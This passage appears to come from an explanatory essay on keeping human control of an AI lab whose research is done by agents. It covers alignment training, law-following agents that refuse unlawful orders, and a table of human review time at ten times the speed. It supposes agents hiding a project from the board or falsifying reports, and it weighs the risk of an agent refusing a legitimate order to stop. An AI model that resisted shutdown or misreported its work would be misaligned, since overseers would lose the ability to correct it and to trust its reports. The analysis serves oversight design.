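Alignment training works on the agents themselves, whereas the measures so far work from outside. It tries to make the agents pursue the lab's aims and ask before they exceed their instructions, which protects the lab's ability to set direction. The training takes time during development, but well-aligned agents don't have to wait for a person at every step, so a lab in a hurry has good reason to prefer it.

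Tests of these dispositions led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which scored worse on alignment than the model before it. But Hacker-Opus passed such tests, so a good score isn't enough reason to remove the other measures. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue in the December proposal that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand.

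Obedience to the lab causes a different problem when the person giving the orders is breaking the law. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and others, proposes that developers design agents to obey the law and refuse unlawful orders, even from the people they work for. It also suggests that the law could give agents duties without making them legal persons. In the earlier example, where a chief executive tells agents to continue a cancelled project and hide it from the board, agents designed this way might refuse to falsify their reports. Their refusal would protect the board's control but make them less obedient to the executive.

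An agent that can refuse orders might also refuse a legitimate order to stop. That risk is smaller if refusing means only that the agent doesn't do the task itself. It could explain why and refer the question to a person the board chose in advance, but it wouldn't resist shutdown, lock anyone out or try to enforce the law. Suppose an executive orders an agent to delete records that a court has told the lab to keep. The agent could decline, but the executive could still switch it off and delete the records himself.

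Many orders aren't clearly lawful or unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal agents, and a lab couldn't operate if its agents stopped work over every such disagreement. Agents that refuse only in clear cases will interrupt less work but miss some violations. There is also little evidence of how reliably agents would refuse an order disguised or split among many copies of an agent. The executive could have the agents retrained not to refuse, so any change to this training should be a decision reserved for the board.

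### A lab that wants to go ten times faster

Suppose a lab that used to take 300 days to develop each new model wants to cut that to 30. Agents take over nearly all of the research, while better methods and more computing power shorten the main training run. The table includes only the time each step holds up other work.

| Step | Days before | Days at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Research, code and small experiments | 150 | 8 |
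| Main training run | 60 | 10 |
| People set goals and limits | 10 | 2 |
| People review code and experiments | 45 | 0 |
| People approve the main training run | 10 | 3 |
| People decide whether to use the new model internally | 15 | 4 |
| People investigate alarms | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 300 | 30 |

With 12 days instead of 90, people can still make the main decisions, but they can't approve each experiment before it runs. They can review safety-critical changes and random samples while the agents keep working, but the lab must then be able to undo any mistakes they find. Approval of the main training run is a natural deadline for this review, because mistakes are harder to remove once the new model has learned from them.

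The lab has to decide whether to use a new model internally before work on the next one begins, since the new model will help to build it. It can decide on public release later, while research continues. Outside evaluators would have to be on site already, because an assessment as long as METR's at Anthropic would take 11 weeks, and by then the lab would have developed two more models and be well into a third.

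The three days set aside for investigating alarms are the weakest part of the plan. If a serious alarm takes two more weeks to investigate, the model takes 44 days and the speed-up falls to 6.8. If this happens with one model in four, the average speed-up is still about nine. The lab can make time for these investigations if it accepts that some models will be late, but managers who have promised a new model every 30 days will have a reason to end the investigations early.

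From this point, faster agents would help less and less. As long as people need 12 days for each model, the lab can't go more than 25 times faster than before, even if the research and training take no time at all. To go 30 times faster, it would have to cut the time people spend on each model by at least two days.
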